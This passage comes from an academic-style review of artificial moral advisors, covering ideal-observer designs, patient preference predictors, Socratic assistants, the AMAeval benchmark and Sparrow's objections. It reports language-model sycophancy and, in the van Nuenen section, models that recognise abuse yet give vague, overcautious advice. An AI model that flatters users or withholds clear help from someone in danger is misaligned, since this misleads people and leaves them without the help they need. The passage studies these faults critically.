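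Many people couldn't tell a program which moral theory they hold. The advisor could instead ask what they consider right in various situations and infer their rules from the answers, much as GenEth does with an ethicist. Users could also choose a ready-made advisor. For example, someone who wants to be a good Catholic but isn't sure what that requires in a hard case could use one that Catholic experts had programmed.

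Like Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, Giubilini and Savulescu draw on ideal observer theory. They model their advisor on the observer that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth held that calling an act right means, roughly, saying that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for example by approving of it. He gave this observer six characteristics, and the advisor shares some of them.

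| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial advisor |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that matter by the user's criteria |
| Can picture and use all those facts at once | Processes far more information than a person can |
| Favours nobody | Favours nobody unless the user tells it to |
| Is free of emotion | Is free of emotion, but can advise on which emotions are appropriate |
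| Is consistent | Gives the same advice for the same criteria and facts |
| Is otherwise a normal human being | Is not a person, but a normal person uses it |

The most important difference is that Firth's observer is absolute, meaning its judgements do not depend on who is asking, whereas the advisor's judgements all have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Suppose two of the nurses caring for the 17-year-old who refuses his antiretrovirals consult the advisor, and one puts his survival first while the other puts his decision first. The advisor would tell the first to give him the drugs and the second to accept his refusal, and it would have worked correctly both times.

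That might help each nurse to be consistent, but the ward can only take one course of action. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share their values with one another's advisors, so that the program accounts for a partner's vegetarianism when the user books a table. Sharing works well for restaurants, where one choice can often suit everybody, but it doesn't determine whose values should prevail when they conflict.

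Giubilini and Savulescu also expect the advice to change people's values. If a user asks how to be as altruistic as possible, the advisor might recommend giving half of their income to charity. The user might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and look for another theory. Giubilini and Savulescu describe this as a route to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which is narrow if people stay within one moral outlook and wide if they also compare it with others.

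They see an advisor that accepts the user's values as a practical first step, though they do not think morality is relative to each person. They would like the advisor to become a "moral adviser and perhaps even persuader". *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026), which builds an advisor out of several language models, calls their model the foundation of the field.

### Do people have fixed values to state?

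Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that this design misunderstands human psychology, because people have no stable list of values that a program could store and apply. People put their values together as a situation requires, and the result varies with their experience, their surroundings and how the problem is described. A single event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change how much weight a person gives to racial equality. Users are never free of such influences, so there is no moment when they could enter their true values. Liu and colleagues add that this flexibility is often useful, because people have to respond to new situations.

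A chatbot can partly answer this objection by asking about the user's values again in each conversation instead of storing a fixed list. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), which discusses personalised language models, acknowledges that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise the values they hold.

However, asking again does not remove the influence of the question's wording. A program could fairly describe the same teenage patient to a nurse in two ways. It might ask whether she would force drugs on a patient who understands his illness and has refused them, or whether she would let a teenager risk his life because he is tired of being in hospital. She might well answer the two questions differently, and the program would then apply whichever value its wording had drawn out.

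Liu and colleagues' other main objection is that users may follow the advice they like and ignore the rest, in which case the advisor provides only "self-reinforcing cheerleading". They cite experiments in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgement if it matched their political and moral intuitions. A program that learned from which advice users followed would worsen the problem by offering more of what they already believed. Language models have a similar fault called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

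This objection is much stronger for some kinds of advice than for others. Hardly anyone has a stake in which bin takes plastic cups, so an environmentalist will probably accept the answer. The nurses have strong feelings about the boy, so they are more likely to dismiss a recommendation that goes against those feelings. The advisor will probably be most effective where users lack facts and least effective where their values conflict.

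Liu and colleagues also borrow an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man cannot decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother, who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he probably already knows what that priest is inclined to say, so choosing the advisor is part of making the decision. The same is true of someone who chooses the Catholic version of the AI advisor over the utilitarian one.

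They also argue that anyone who can tell good moral advice from bad already has the knowledge they need, which makes the advice largely redundant. This goes too far, because people often recognise a good argument that they would never have thought of, just as they can see that a crossword answer is right after failing to find it.

Liu and colleagues think an advisor has the best prospects in medicine. Hospitals have trained ethicists who could help build it, many records, and a familiar framework in the four principles. But they also warn about Watson, the IBM system that Giubilini and Savulescu had used as an example of what such software could do. Watson recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and its only criterion was how long a patient would survive without disease, so it did not consider the patient's own values. IBM shelved the project in 2020.

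### Predicting what a patient would want

In a hospital, the patient's values matter most, but a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia may be unable to state them. Doctors then look for an advance directive, a document setting out the patient's wishes. If there isn't one, they usually ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates often get this wrong, and having to decide can cause them lasting distress.

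The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. It would estimate what a patient would want by comparing the patient's characteristics and circumstances with data on the treatments that other people prefer. A later proposal, the "autonomy algorithm", would also use health records and social media. The doctor or surrogate would consult the program, but its advice would be based on the patient's values.

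*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 44 publications on AI in clinical ethics, many of which discuss these predictors. Of the five tools the review lists, only METHAD existed, as a proof of concept. Only one of the 44 publications reported empirical research, so most of the reasons in the review are predictions about what such tools would do.

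Supporters expect better predictions to give more patients the treatment they would have chosen. Surrogates would have evidence, which could relieve some of their burden. Small hospitals without an ethics service could also get help. Critics reply that an algorithm with a good average record can still be wrong about an individual. People's preferences are also unstable, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. A surrogate who disagrees with the program might feel more distress.

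The two sides also disagree about fairness. Some writers hope that a program would be less biased than doctors, but Benzinger and colleagues mostly found arguments that it could be biased itself. The training data could carry existing injustices into the predictions, and a hospital or insurer could adjust a program to save money.

This list includes a dispute about accuracy and a dispute about autonomy. Researchers could settle much of the first by asking patients what they want and testing whether the program or the patients' relatives guess the answers better. Such an experiment would not settle whether a correct guess respects a patient's autonomy, since a patient may want the people who love them to make the decision even if a program would guess better.

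The 17-year-old can speak for himself, so nobody needs to predict his wishes. If he lost consciousness, a program that relied on general data would probably predict that he wanted antiretrovirals, since most people with HIV presumably do. The staff would know that he doesn't, because he has told them. A patient who felt the same way but had never said so would be assumed to want what most patients want.

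Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 German anaesthesiologists and 200 German internists about such a program. These doctors often treat patients unable to decide for themselves. They read a description of an imaginary predictor, rated statements about it, and wrote down the opportunities and risks they saw.

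Doctors mentioned opportunities such as faster decisions (122 doctors), objectivity or less bias (88), and general improvements to the process (50). The most common fear, which 146 doctors raised, was that the program would dehumanise decisions. Another 55 worried that doctors would rely on it too much, and 46 that it would make wrong predictions. Three doctors saw no risks, and 21 saw no new opportunities.

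The doctors were more positive about human ethics services. About 82% said their hospital had one, and 59% of that group had used it. Among those without access, 92% wanted it. The doctors came from an online panel that paid them ten euros each, and 69% were men, so they do not represent the profession perfectly. None of them had used the program they were judging, and their answers cannot show what patients would think of it.

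One doctor commented that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate and that the program would not allow for them. Another pointed out that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A predictor trained mainly on healthy people's answers could therefore recommend too little treatment for disabled patients. Researchers could test for this before any hospital used the predictor.

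### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object to advisors that apply the user's values for two reasons. First, users do too little, because after entering their values they only accept or reject the advice. They need not understand how their values led to it, and if the machine stopped working they might decide no better than before. Second, the advisor has no reason to question the values themselves. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had proposed an earlier version in which users rank values from a list, and recognised that it might encourage deference instead of deeper reflection.

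Lara and Deckers want a program that helps users to reason, as Socrates did by questioning people's definitions until they saw the faults. The user proposes a solution, the program questions it, and the user makes the final decision. They give the program six functions:

- checking the factual claims behind a judgement
- clarifying the concepts in it
- pointing out errors of logic and inconsistencies
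- comparing the judgement with ethical theories, the law and common opinion
- warning users about anything that may impair their thinking, such as hunger or lack of sleep
- advising on how to carry out the decision.

Programs worked in this order long before chatbots. One was ETHICS 1, which examined physicians' treatment plans for cancer patients. It was the prototype of the expert critic that Tridle and colleagues proposed in 1995. Its designers identified three ethical issues for such plans and worked out one, which they called "Guinea pig" treatment, in detail.

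Lara and Deckers describe other early programs, including one about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who insisted that his doctors stop treating him. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and periodically asked the user whether to grant his request. It then presented information that might change the user's mind. Its makers prepared this material for a single case, whereas a language model can respond to whatever the user types.

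A nurse might write that the staff should give the 17-year-old the antiretrovirals because he doesn't understand what he is refusing. The assistant asks what she has seen that suggests this. She concedes that he has understood his illness for years, but now says his refusal isn't a real choice because he is exhausted. The assistant asks whether he would have to be rested for it to be a real choice, or whether it would be enough if he still felt the same way next week. She chooses the second.

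The assistant then asks whether she would also disregard his answer if he were just as tired but agreed to take the drugs. She would not, because refusing is so much more dangerous. The assistant points out that her argument is now based on the danger and no longer on his understanding. It adds that some ethicists require a clearer understanding for riskier choices, while others object that this lets doctors overrule anyone who disagrees with them.

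Finally, the assistant asks what the patient is refusing. The nurse realises that he may be rejecting the constant interventions more than the drugs. Instead of forcing the next dose, she decides to ask him which parts of the routine the ward could drop. The assistant helps her plan that conversation.

The nurse has corrected a factual claim, separated two arguments and found an option she had missed. She still doesn't know what to do if the boy keeps refusing, and the assistant will not tell her.

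The assistant is also less neutral than it looks. If it had begun by asking how the staff would force drugs on him twice a day, the nurse might have reached a different decision. Its question about consistency assumes that people should be consistent, and Lara and Deckers argue elsewhere in the article that this is a value judgement and not a truth of logic. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, note that comparing a judgement with ethical theories and common opinion also brings in moral content, although Lara and Deckers present it as neutral information. Most users would share these modest assumptions, but it was still the designers who chose them.

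Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends the questioning approach by appealing to autonomy. He argues that people govern themselves only if they identify with their values after thinking about them and have the self-control to act on them. This rules out machines that decide for people, as well as nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a particular moral view, even if they remain free to resist. Giubilini and Savulescu's "persuader" would meet this standard only if it persuaded people with reasons.

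Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) offer a different defence in *Rage against the authority machines*. They compare telling someone that it is raining, which requires the person to trust the speaker, with pointing at the window so that the person can see the rain. Even a joke can work like pointing. In one of their examples, a colleague jokes that a biologist has botched her statistics, and the biologist checks and finds a real mistake.

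If this is right, a machine can ask useful moral questions without being a moral expert, which is a considerable advantage over a machine that gives verdicts. But bad questions can still do harm. A tired nurse, for example, could lose confidence in a sound first judgement after ten clever questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) nevertheless describes these systems in the same role, as facilitators of reflection rather than arbiters.

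### What a benchmark counts as good help

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, agree that an assistant should support people's own deliberation, but object that Lara and Deckers never specify what kind of reasoning the assistant should produce. Their benchmark, AMAeval, tests language models on two steps.

The first step turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation. Given a situation q and a value v such as loyalty, the model must find a precept p = ψ(q, v) such that someone who followed it would be acting loyally. Galatolo and colleagues call this abductive reasoning, because the model starts with the value and looks for conduct that would amount to it. In the second step, which is deductive, the model checks whether a consequence c of each action satisfies the precept (E(p, c) = 1) or contradicts it (E(p, c) = 0). The model must give its reasons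 at both steps.

In one example, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die. The model starts with the value of sanctity, derives the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, and concludes that helping the patient would violate it. Most of the moral judgment is made in choosing the precept, because the verdict then follows almost automatically. In the antiretroviral case, the value of care could produce either "protect him from a foreseeable illness" or "do not force drugs on him twice a day".

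To build the benchmark, Galatolo and colleagues had OpenAI models write dilemmas, along with good and bad reasoning about them, and asked people with graduate-level education to rate the reasoning. They then tested 18 models that anyone can download. These models rated the same reasoning and wrote their own, which an automatic classifier scored.

A version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had the best overall score, 62.2, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.2 had the worst, 24.5. The classifier accepted 97% of the top model's reasoning when the model applied precepts, but only 70% when it derived them. Every other model except the small Llama also did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. The classifier matched the human ratings only about three quarters of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Galatolo and colleagues left out closed models and models that reason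 at length before answering. Current chatbots are far more capable than the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between deriving a precept and applying it is still useful.

Galatolo and colleagues have moved some way from Socrates's idea of good help. The benchmark rewards a model for explaining what a value requires, but doesn't test whether it can ask a good question or whether a user reasons better afterwards. They take the values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral judgements, rather than from the individual user. In practice, they say, the "relevant moral authorities" of a population should supply the values.

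### People who need a clear answer

For someone in danger, another question may be worse than a blunt recommendation. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four inexpensive language models 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, where users vote on replies. He gave the models no instructions and compared their advice with the highest-voted suitable comment on each post.

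In one post, a woman says her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter calls this controlling behaviour, tells her she doesn't need his permission to live her life, and advises her to start making an exit plan. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano calls her frustration understandable and suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

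To measure this difference, van Nuenen counted words and phrases about leaving, such as "break up" and "walk away", and about staying, such as "work through" and "forgive". The leave ratio is the share of these terms that are about leaving. He also examined 153 posts on which at least 70% of the suitable comments used the language of leaving. Most of these posts described abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

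| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did. But on 891 posts that all four models had classified as harmful, their average leave ratio was only 0.39, against 0.64 for the forum. Van Nuenen calls this "recognition without authorization" because the models identify the harm but stop short of telling people that they may act on it.

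He also argues that the models apply the same ceiling however clear the situation is, because the gap is widest on the high-consensus posts. The figures only partly support this. He selected those posts for their language about leaving, which would raise the forum's ratio anyway. The models' ratios also rose, so they did respond to clearer cases, but they started out much more cautious, and their average was about half the forum's both times.

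The forum is not a standard of good advice either. Van Nuenen stresses that its voting system rewards certainty, and that its members hear one side of the story and cannot check whether the person is able to leave. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts, so the consensus may partly reflect how familiar the story is. The models were also small and cheap. When van Nuenen asked them to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, which suggests that some of their caution is a default style that developers could change.

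None of these models was a Socratic assistant, and vague reassurance is not Socratic questioning. A good Socratic assistant might have asked the woman whether she felt safe and what would happen if she disagreed with her husband. But under Lara and Deckers's rules, it would not have told her to make an exit plan unless she had first decided to leave.

Frush and Curlin (2026), in *Who am I to Say?*, make a similar complaint about human ethicists. They argue that clinical ethics consultants used to make moral judgements and recommendations, but now mostly withhold their own views and manage the procedure for resolving conflicts. They want consultants to work out which goods and harms are at stake and recommend a course of action, including when nurses ask for help with the boy's next dose.

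This argument supports directive advice, but not necessarily from a machine. Frush and Curlin want consultants to treat their training as "moral formation" that gives them the skill and wisdom to counsel well. Someone who thinks a machine cannot acquire wisdom could agree with them about consultants and still want the machine only to ask questions. The process of consultation may also have value in itself. One doctor in the German survey valued ethics consultations because the staff and relatives stop, step back from the pressures of time and money, and ask whether what they are doing is good. If a machine gave them a recommendation instantly, they might no longer have a reason to stop.

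The woman and the nurses need different things. Few informed people would dispute that her husband's behaviour is wrong, and delay could put her in danger, so an advisor should tell her plainly that it is wrong and help her find a safe way out. Informed people do disagree about the boy, and the nurses would not learn that from a confident verdict. After questioning them, an advisor could still offer an opinion if they asked for one, as long as it also gave the opposing case. But busy staff might learn to skip the questions and go straight to the opinion.

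### Users with bad values

Suppose a nurse believes that young people should do as they are told and that their refusals don't count. An advisor that applied her values would recommend forcing the drugs on the boy, and would help her do wrong more consistently. Galatolo and colleagues warn that such an advisor could be an echo chamber, and that helping people follow their existing principles can hardly make them better people if those principles are bad.

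Giubilini and Savulescu respond by proposing "moral filters". A group of moral experts would set basic limits, such as a ban on advice about killing or stealing, and users could apply any values they liked within those limits. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that liberal societies already work this way, enforcing a few rules on everyone without first settling whether morality is objective. They accept that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, but think this is tolerable if users know about it.

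Liu and colleagues doubt that the exceptions are so rare. For example, a filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. Galatolo and colleagues object that setting the limits means taking a position on right and wrong, which the design was supposed to leave to the user. That is true, but designers would have to agree only on the worst conduct, which is easier than agreeing about antiretrovirals.

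But such a minimal filter would not stop the nurse, because she does not intend to kill or steal. The hospital could add a rule that staff must take a mature minor's wishes seriously. This would protect the boy better, but only by putting the hospital's values above the nurse's.

The assistant might do more by questioning the nurse. If it asked why a birthday should matter so much when the patient understands his illness as well as an adult would, she might change her mind. But some bad values are consistent, such as those of an egoist who accepts that everyone else may be equally selfish. Lara and Deckers doubt that any computer could judge whether to follow an egoist's conclusions, so their assistant could do little more than tell him that most people disagree. That may be acceptable when users' mistakes harm only themselves. In a hospital, the nurse's bad values would harm a patient who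 did not choose the program and never entered any values into it.

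## The case against taking moral advice from machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that designers misunderstand what moral advice is when they assume that a nurse may properly consult a machine for it. Designers disagree about whose values the machine should use, but they share this assumption.

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) compares three men who act on advice. Adam is the only child of a man who is in a coma after a car crash and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists to reproduce the advice a panel of experts would give. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.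 The other two have ordinary problems. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a mechanic tell him how to fix his car.

Brian and Charles are being sensible. Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam foolish, although his app is much like what METHAD's designers were trying to build. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Technical advice is as good as it is reliable, and it doesn't matter who gives it. Anyone with the right skill could solve the problem in the user's place.
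2. A moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Nobody else can take over the decision, and any remorse afterwards will be about what that person did.
3. The weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it and how they have lived.
4. Advisors have this authority only if they can stand behind their words. This takes a life that shows they understand what is at stake, and a face, body and voice that let others tell wisdom from glibness.
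5. A machine has no such life, and no such face, body or voice.
6. So a machine cannot have moral authority. At most, it can advise people in the way a book does.

Sparrow takes the idea of authority from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who starts from the ordinary remark that someone "has something to say" on a subject. Another person may use the same words and still have nothing to say. In Sparrow's example, a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when printed on a tea towel. The nurses caring for the 17-year-old would hear "Sometimes you have to let them refuse" differently if it came from a nurse who had once honoured a refusal and watched the patient die than if it came from a student on her first placement.

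Gaita also thinks moral reasoning can go wrong in a way that arithmetic can't. If Brian gets a sum wrong because he is tired, the mistake is the wrong figure, not the tiredness. But shallow or sentimental thinking about a dying father is itself a mistake. So Adam can be at fault even if the app gave him the best available answer.

Sparrow does not think ethics is a matter of opinion, since Adam can't make his decision right just by approving of it. He also accepts that people should often seek advice. Anyone can tell Adam what his father's life would be like or explain how a utilitarian would reason, but Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice.

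The story about Adam supports less of this argument than it seems to. Adam would have been equally shallow if he had phoned the panel of experts, done what they said and slept just as well, so the fault may lie in how he used the advice. Premise 3 also doesn't follow from premise 2. Whether to have chemotherapy is the patient's own decision, but the weight of an oncologist's advice depends mostly on how much the oncologist knows. And Sparrow denies that "ethical expertise" exists, an objection that applies to clinical ethicists as well as to programs that imitate them.

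Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument beyond ethics. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action, because the speaker takes on a commitment that others can ask them to defend. They argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, so a machine can't assert anything. Its output is like the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red" in front of red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has made no claim. On this view, a machine's output can justify a belief only if a human vouches for it.

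Brian's mortgage app now needs someone to vouch for it too, so this argument can't explain why Adam's app is worse. The difference might be that an accountant can check the mortgage app's sums. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person of sound judgement may sometimes vouch for a machine just because they have seen it work reliably over time. It is much less clear how anyone could establish such a record for moral advice, a problem philosophers were already debating about human advisors.

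### Taking someone else's word for it

Moral deference means adopting a moral judgement because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. Most advisors in this literature are friends or priests, but in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map gives directions. Relying on the app seems wrong even if its answers are true, although relying on a map seems fine.

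Howell points out that some kinds of deference are worse than others. A person who gives up meat because a scientist says that animals suffer is deferring about a fact. A person who asks a priest how to weigh honesty against honouring their parents is relying on the priest to work out what their existing values imply. Howell is most troubled by people who ask the priest what to value. By this measure, Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is harmless when it finds the right recycling bin and more worrying when it weighs a nurse's values for her. A program that gives her the values of ethicists she has never met is more worrying still.

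On one view, the fault in deferring to a machine about morality lies in the person rather than the act, because someone who refuses to defer may do something worse. Virtue, on this view, requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together. Someone who learns from an app that they should help the needy may know this is true and still feel nothing.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks deference leaves out understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. A nurse who understands why the staff should honour the boy's refusal can follow someone else's explanation and put it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. People develop these abilities through practice, so being told a verdict isn't enough to acquire them.

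Understanding matters partly because it helps with later cases. If the program only told the nurse to honour this refusal, she would have to ask again when another patient refused dialysis. Hills also thinks understanding affects the worth of an action. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills accepts, though, that deferring is sometimes better than relying on one's own judgement, especially for people whose judgement is poor.

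Sarah McGrath agrees that acting without understanding detracts from an action. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she also doubts that people can identify moral experts. People have to rely on their own moral reasoning to check whether an advisor answered a hard moral question correctly.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people rely on each other's moral judgement all the time, and for good reasons. In one example, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl at school and insist that they are only teasing. Susan suspects that she is biased in their favour, so she asks someone else whether it is bullying. Thinking about it more might not help her, because the same bias would affect her thinking. Other people may also be better at spotting unfairness or racism, as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray.

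Sliwa thinks the examples that make moral deference look bad have something else wrong with them. One man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. He shouldn't have needed to ask, but having asked, he should certainly listen. Another person always consults her mother so that she can blame her mother later. A third gives up meat on one friend's word, although thoughtful people disagree about eating meat and another friend might have said the opposite. Sliwa compares her to someone who owns a disputed Monet and believes whichever expert they happened to consult.

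She replies to McGrath that people have no independent check on their own moral judgement either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer their own judgement to a friend's. She also argues that acting on advice can have moral worth, because someone who asks a better judge out of a desire to do the right thing is already acting well.

Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that deference can be a duty because, other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a nurse judges refusals correctly 80% of the time and an advisor 95% of the time. She would then make four times as many wrong decisions by trusting herself. Enoch still finds deference "fishy", and he explains this by what moral emotions are about. A good nurse is moved more by the boy's exhaustion and the danger he is in than by the abstract thought that something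 is wrong, which is all that a bare verdict gives her.

Supporters and critics of moral deference disagree less than they seem to. McGrath (2023) argues that deferring can make sense even if there are no full moral experts. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, accepts a moderate version of the case against deference but thinks that the usual explanations for it, including those based on understanding and virtue, all fail.

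Sliwa's and Enoch's arguments that deference is sometimes right are stronger than the arguments against it, but they support deferring to machines less than one might expect. Enoch's duty to defer applies only if the nurse has good reason to think that the advisor is more reliable than she is. Sliwa's point about controversy rules out deferring to anyone on the antiretroviral case, since informed people disagree about it. That leaves cases on which ethicists agree but a tired or biased nurse might go wrong, which are the cases MedEthEx's designers chose for it.

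Hills's objection is strongest against a program that returns only a verdict. It is weaker against a chatbot that explains its recommendation, because the nurse can try to understand the reasons, and against Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, which makes her do most of the reasoning herself.

Most of the objections to machine advice count against human advisors too:

| Objection | Human advisors | Machines |
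|---|---|---|
| The user adopts a verdict without understanding it | Applies if they give only a verdict | Applies if they give only a verdict |
| Nobody can check the advisor's moral record independently | Applies | Applies |
| The user remains responsible for the decision | Applies | Applies |
| The advisor has never faced anything similar | Applies to some, such as a newly trained ethicist | Applies to all |
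| The advisor cannot answer for the advice or feel remorse about it | Does not normally apply | Applies to all, on Sparrow's view |

Only the points about experience and answerability could justify a rule against machines in particular. Sliwa, who is otherwise on the other side, gives some support to the point about experience. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she criticises Hills's account for leaving out how important first-hand experience is in coming to understand a moral matter.

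### What a clinician promises

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) make a medical version of the argument from answerability in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. They base it on the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality, meaning that doctors' duties come from the purpose of medicine itself, which is the good of the sick person in front of them. Illness makes patients dependent on people who know more than they do. Doctors respond with what Pellegrino called an "act of profession", a public commitment to use their knowledge for the patient's good.

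Pellegrino thought that a clinician has to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that AI helps with the diagnosis and the list of treatments. But they argue that deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom, which they call by its Greek name, phronesis. They divide the clinician's responsibility into three parts:

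- Epistemic responsibility is answering for how general knowledge applies to a particular patient.
- Relational responsibility is responding to the patient as someone who is suffering.
- Phronetic responsibility is using practical wisdom to find the right action for this patient, given his values and circumstances.

They argue that a machine can bear none of these because it is not conscious, lacks moral sensitivity and cannot take responsibility for anything. A program might estimate how quickly the 17-year-old would fall ill without antiretrovirals, but it could not promise to look after him if he did, or be the person he trusts with his fear of more treatment.

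Omeljančiuk and colleagues also avoided building their account on the four principles because they worry that developers could turn any clear list of principles into software, which might one day overrule the clinician's ethical judgement. METHAD already turns the four principles into software, although its designers meant it only to advise.

The argument gives a good reason not to let a machine replace the boy's doctor, but much less reason to stop the doctor from consulting one. Doctors may read textbooks, which can't make an act of profession either. A philosopher on the hospital's ethics committee has made no such commitment to the boy, so anyone making the argument would also have to explain why the committee may advise on his care but a program may not.

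Omeljančiuk and colleagues would allow these tools, but they want clinicians to have the authority to interpret and reject the output. They say clinicians fail in their professional responsibility if they decline, without justification, to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors. They also say that clinicians are "presently" better at telling what is clinically right from what is statistically probable. That claim, like Goodman and colleagues' case for human decisions, may not last because it depends on how well humans and machines perform, while their points about promises and suffering do not.

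### Replies to Sparrow

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, retells Adam's story with a different machine. Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed and running out of time, and he has considered flipping a coin. He realises that he knew his father best, and that Hal knows him best. He takes Hal's advice, knowing that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with the result.

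Gogoshin expects readers not to blame this Adam. The new story keeps premise 2, since the decision is still Adam's, but challenges premise 3, that the weight of advice depends on the life of whoever gives it. Gogoshin also uses the tea towel example against Sparrow. Someone might read a message on a tea towel, knowing nothing about its author, think it over, and decide to live by it. Gogoshin doubts that a machine would need to feel remorse to detect what matters morally.

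The tea towel example is the better reply. It shows that words can deserve attention for what they say, at least if the reader thinks them through. Hal is less convincing as an advisor, because predicting what Adam would choose is different from telling him what he should choose. If Adam tended to put his own comfort first, an accurate Hal would predict that too. Gogoshin concedes that good advisors point out things people have missed, and that Hal may lack the values of its own that it would need to do this. Adam is also in an emergency, and Howell already thinks that people should defer in emergencies.

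Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, a 2022 essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, describes a couple, Ann and Greg, who want a child but worry about the effect on the environment. They ask an app whether to have a child, adopt or remain childless, and it recommends remaining childless. Møller argues that following this advice could be reasonable if the app were a better judge than they are of how to live up to their commitments.

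Møller attacks premises 3 and 4 with counterexamples:

- Nobody needs to see a face or hear a tone of voice to recognise wisdom. Readers find it in books, and a paralysed army veteran could show it through a synthetic voice.
- People don't have to assess an advisor's wisdom and compassion for themselves, because they can take a trusted friend's word for it.
- An advisor needn't have moral authority at all. Henry is a shy, stuttering Christian who has good judgement about Christian morality but rarely advises anyone. His family are right to listen to him, and so is anyone who learns from them how good his judgement is.

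These examples refute the part of premise 4 about faces and voices, but they are much less effective against the part about lives. The veteran is worth hearing because of what he has been through, and Henry has spent years trying to live by the values he advises on. Møller then proposes two credentials for a good moral judge: freedom from distorting influences and relevant moral experience, which he describes as learning by doing. A machine might acquire the first, but the second requires much of what Sparrow said machines lack.

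A chatbot's defenders could answer that its training text includes countless accounts by people who have faced such choices. This helps if the chatbot directs the nurses to a real account of forced treatment, but then the authority belongs to the person who lived through it. If the chatbot makes up an account, the nurses might still learn from it, as they might from a novel, but they would be wrong to treat it as evidence of what forced treatment is like.

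Møller doubts that people will ever be comfortable consulting an app to make their hardest choices. He is more hopeful about questions such as whether a colleague's treatment amounts to harassment, where a friend at work may be biased and an outsider may see more clearly.

### What follows if Sparrow is right

Participants in this debate often conflate three conclusions: that machines cannot give moral advice, that people should not defer to machines on moral questions, and that institutions should not deploy them as moral advisers. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

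Whether machines can give moral advice depends on what counts as giving it. Chatbots offer guidance that people are free to reject, but Sparrow denies that this guidance can have the authority of advice from a person who stands behind it. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, observes that critics such as Sparrow don't always make clear whether they deny only that machines can be full moral agents, or also that machines can be functionally moral, which requires much less.

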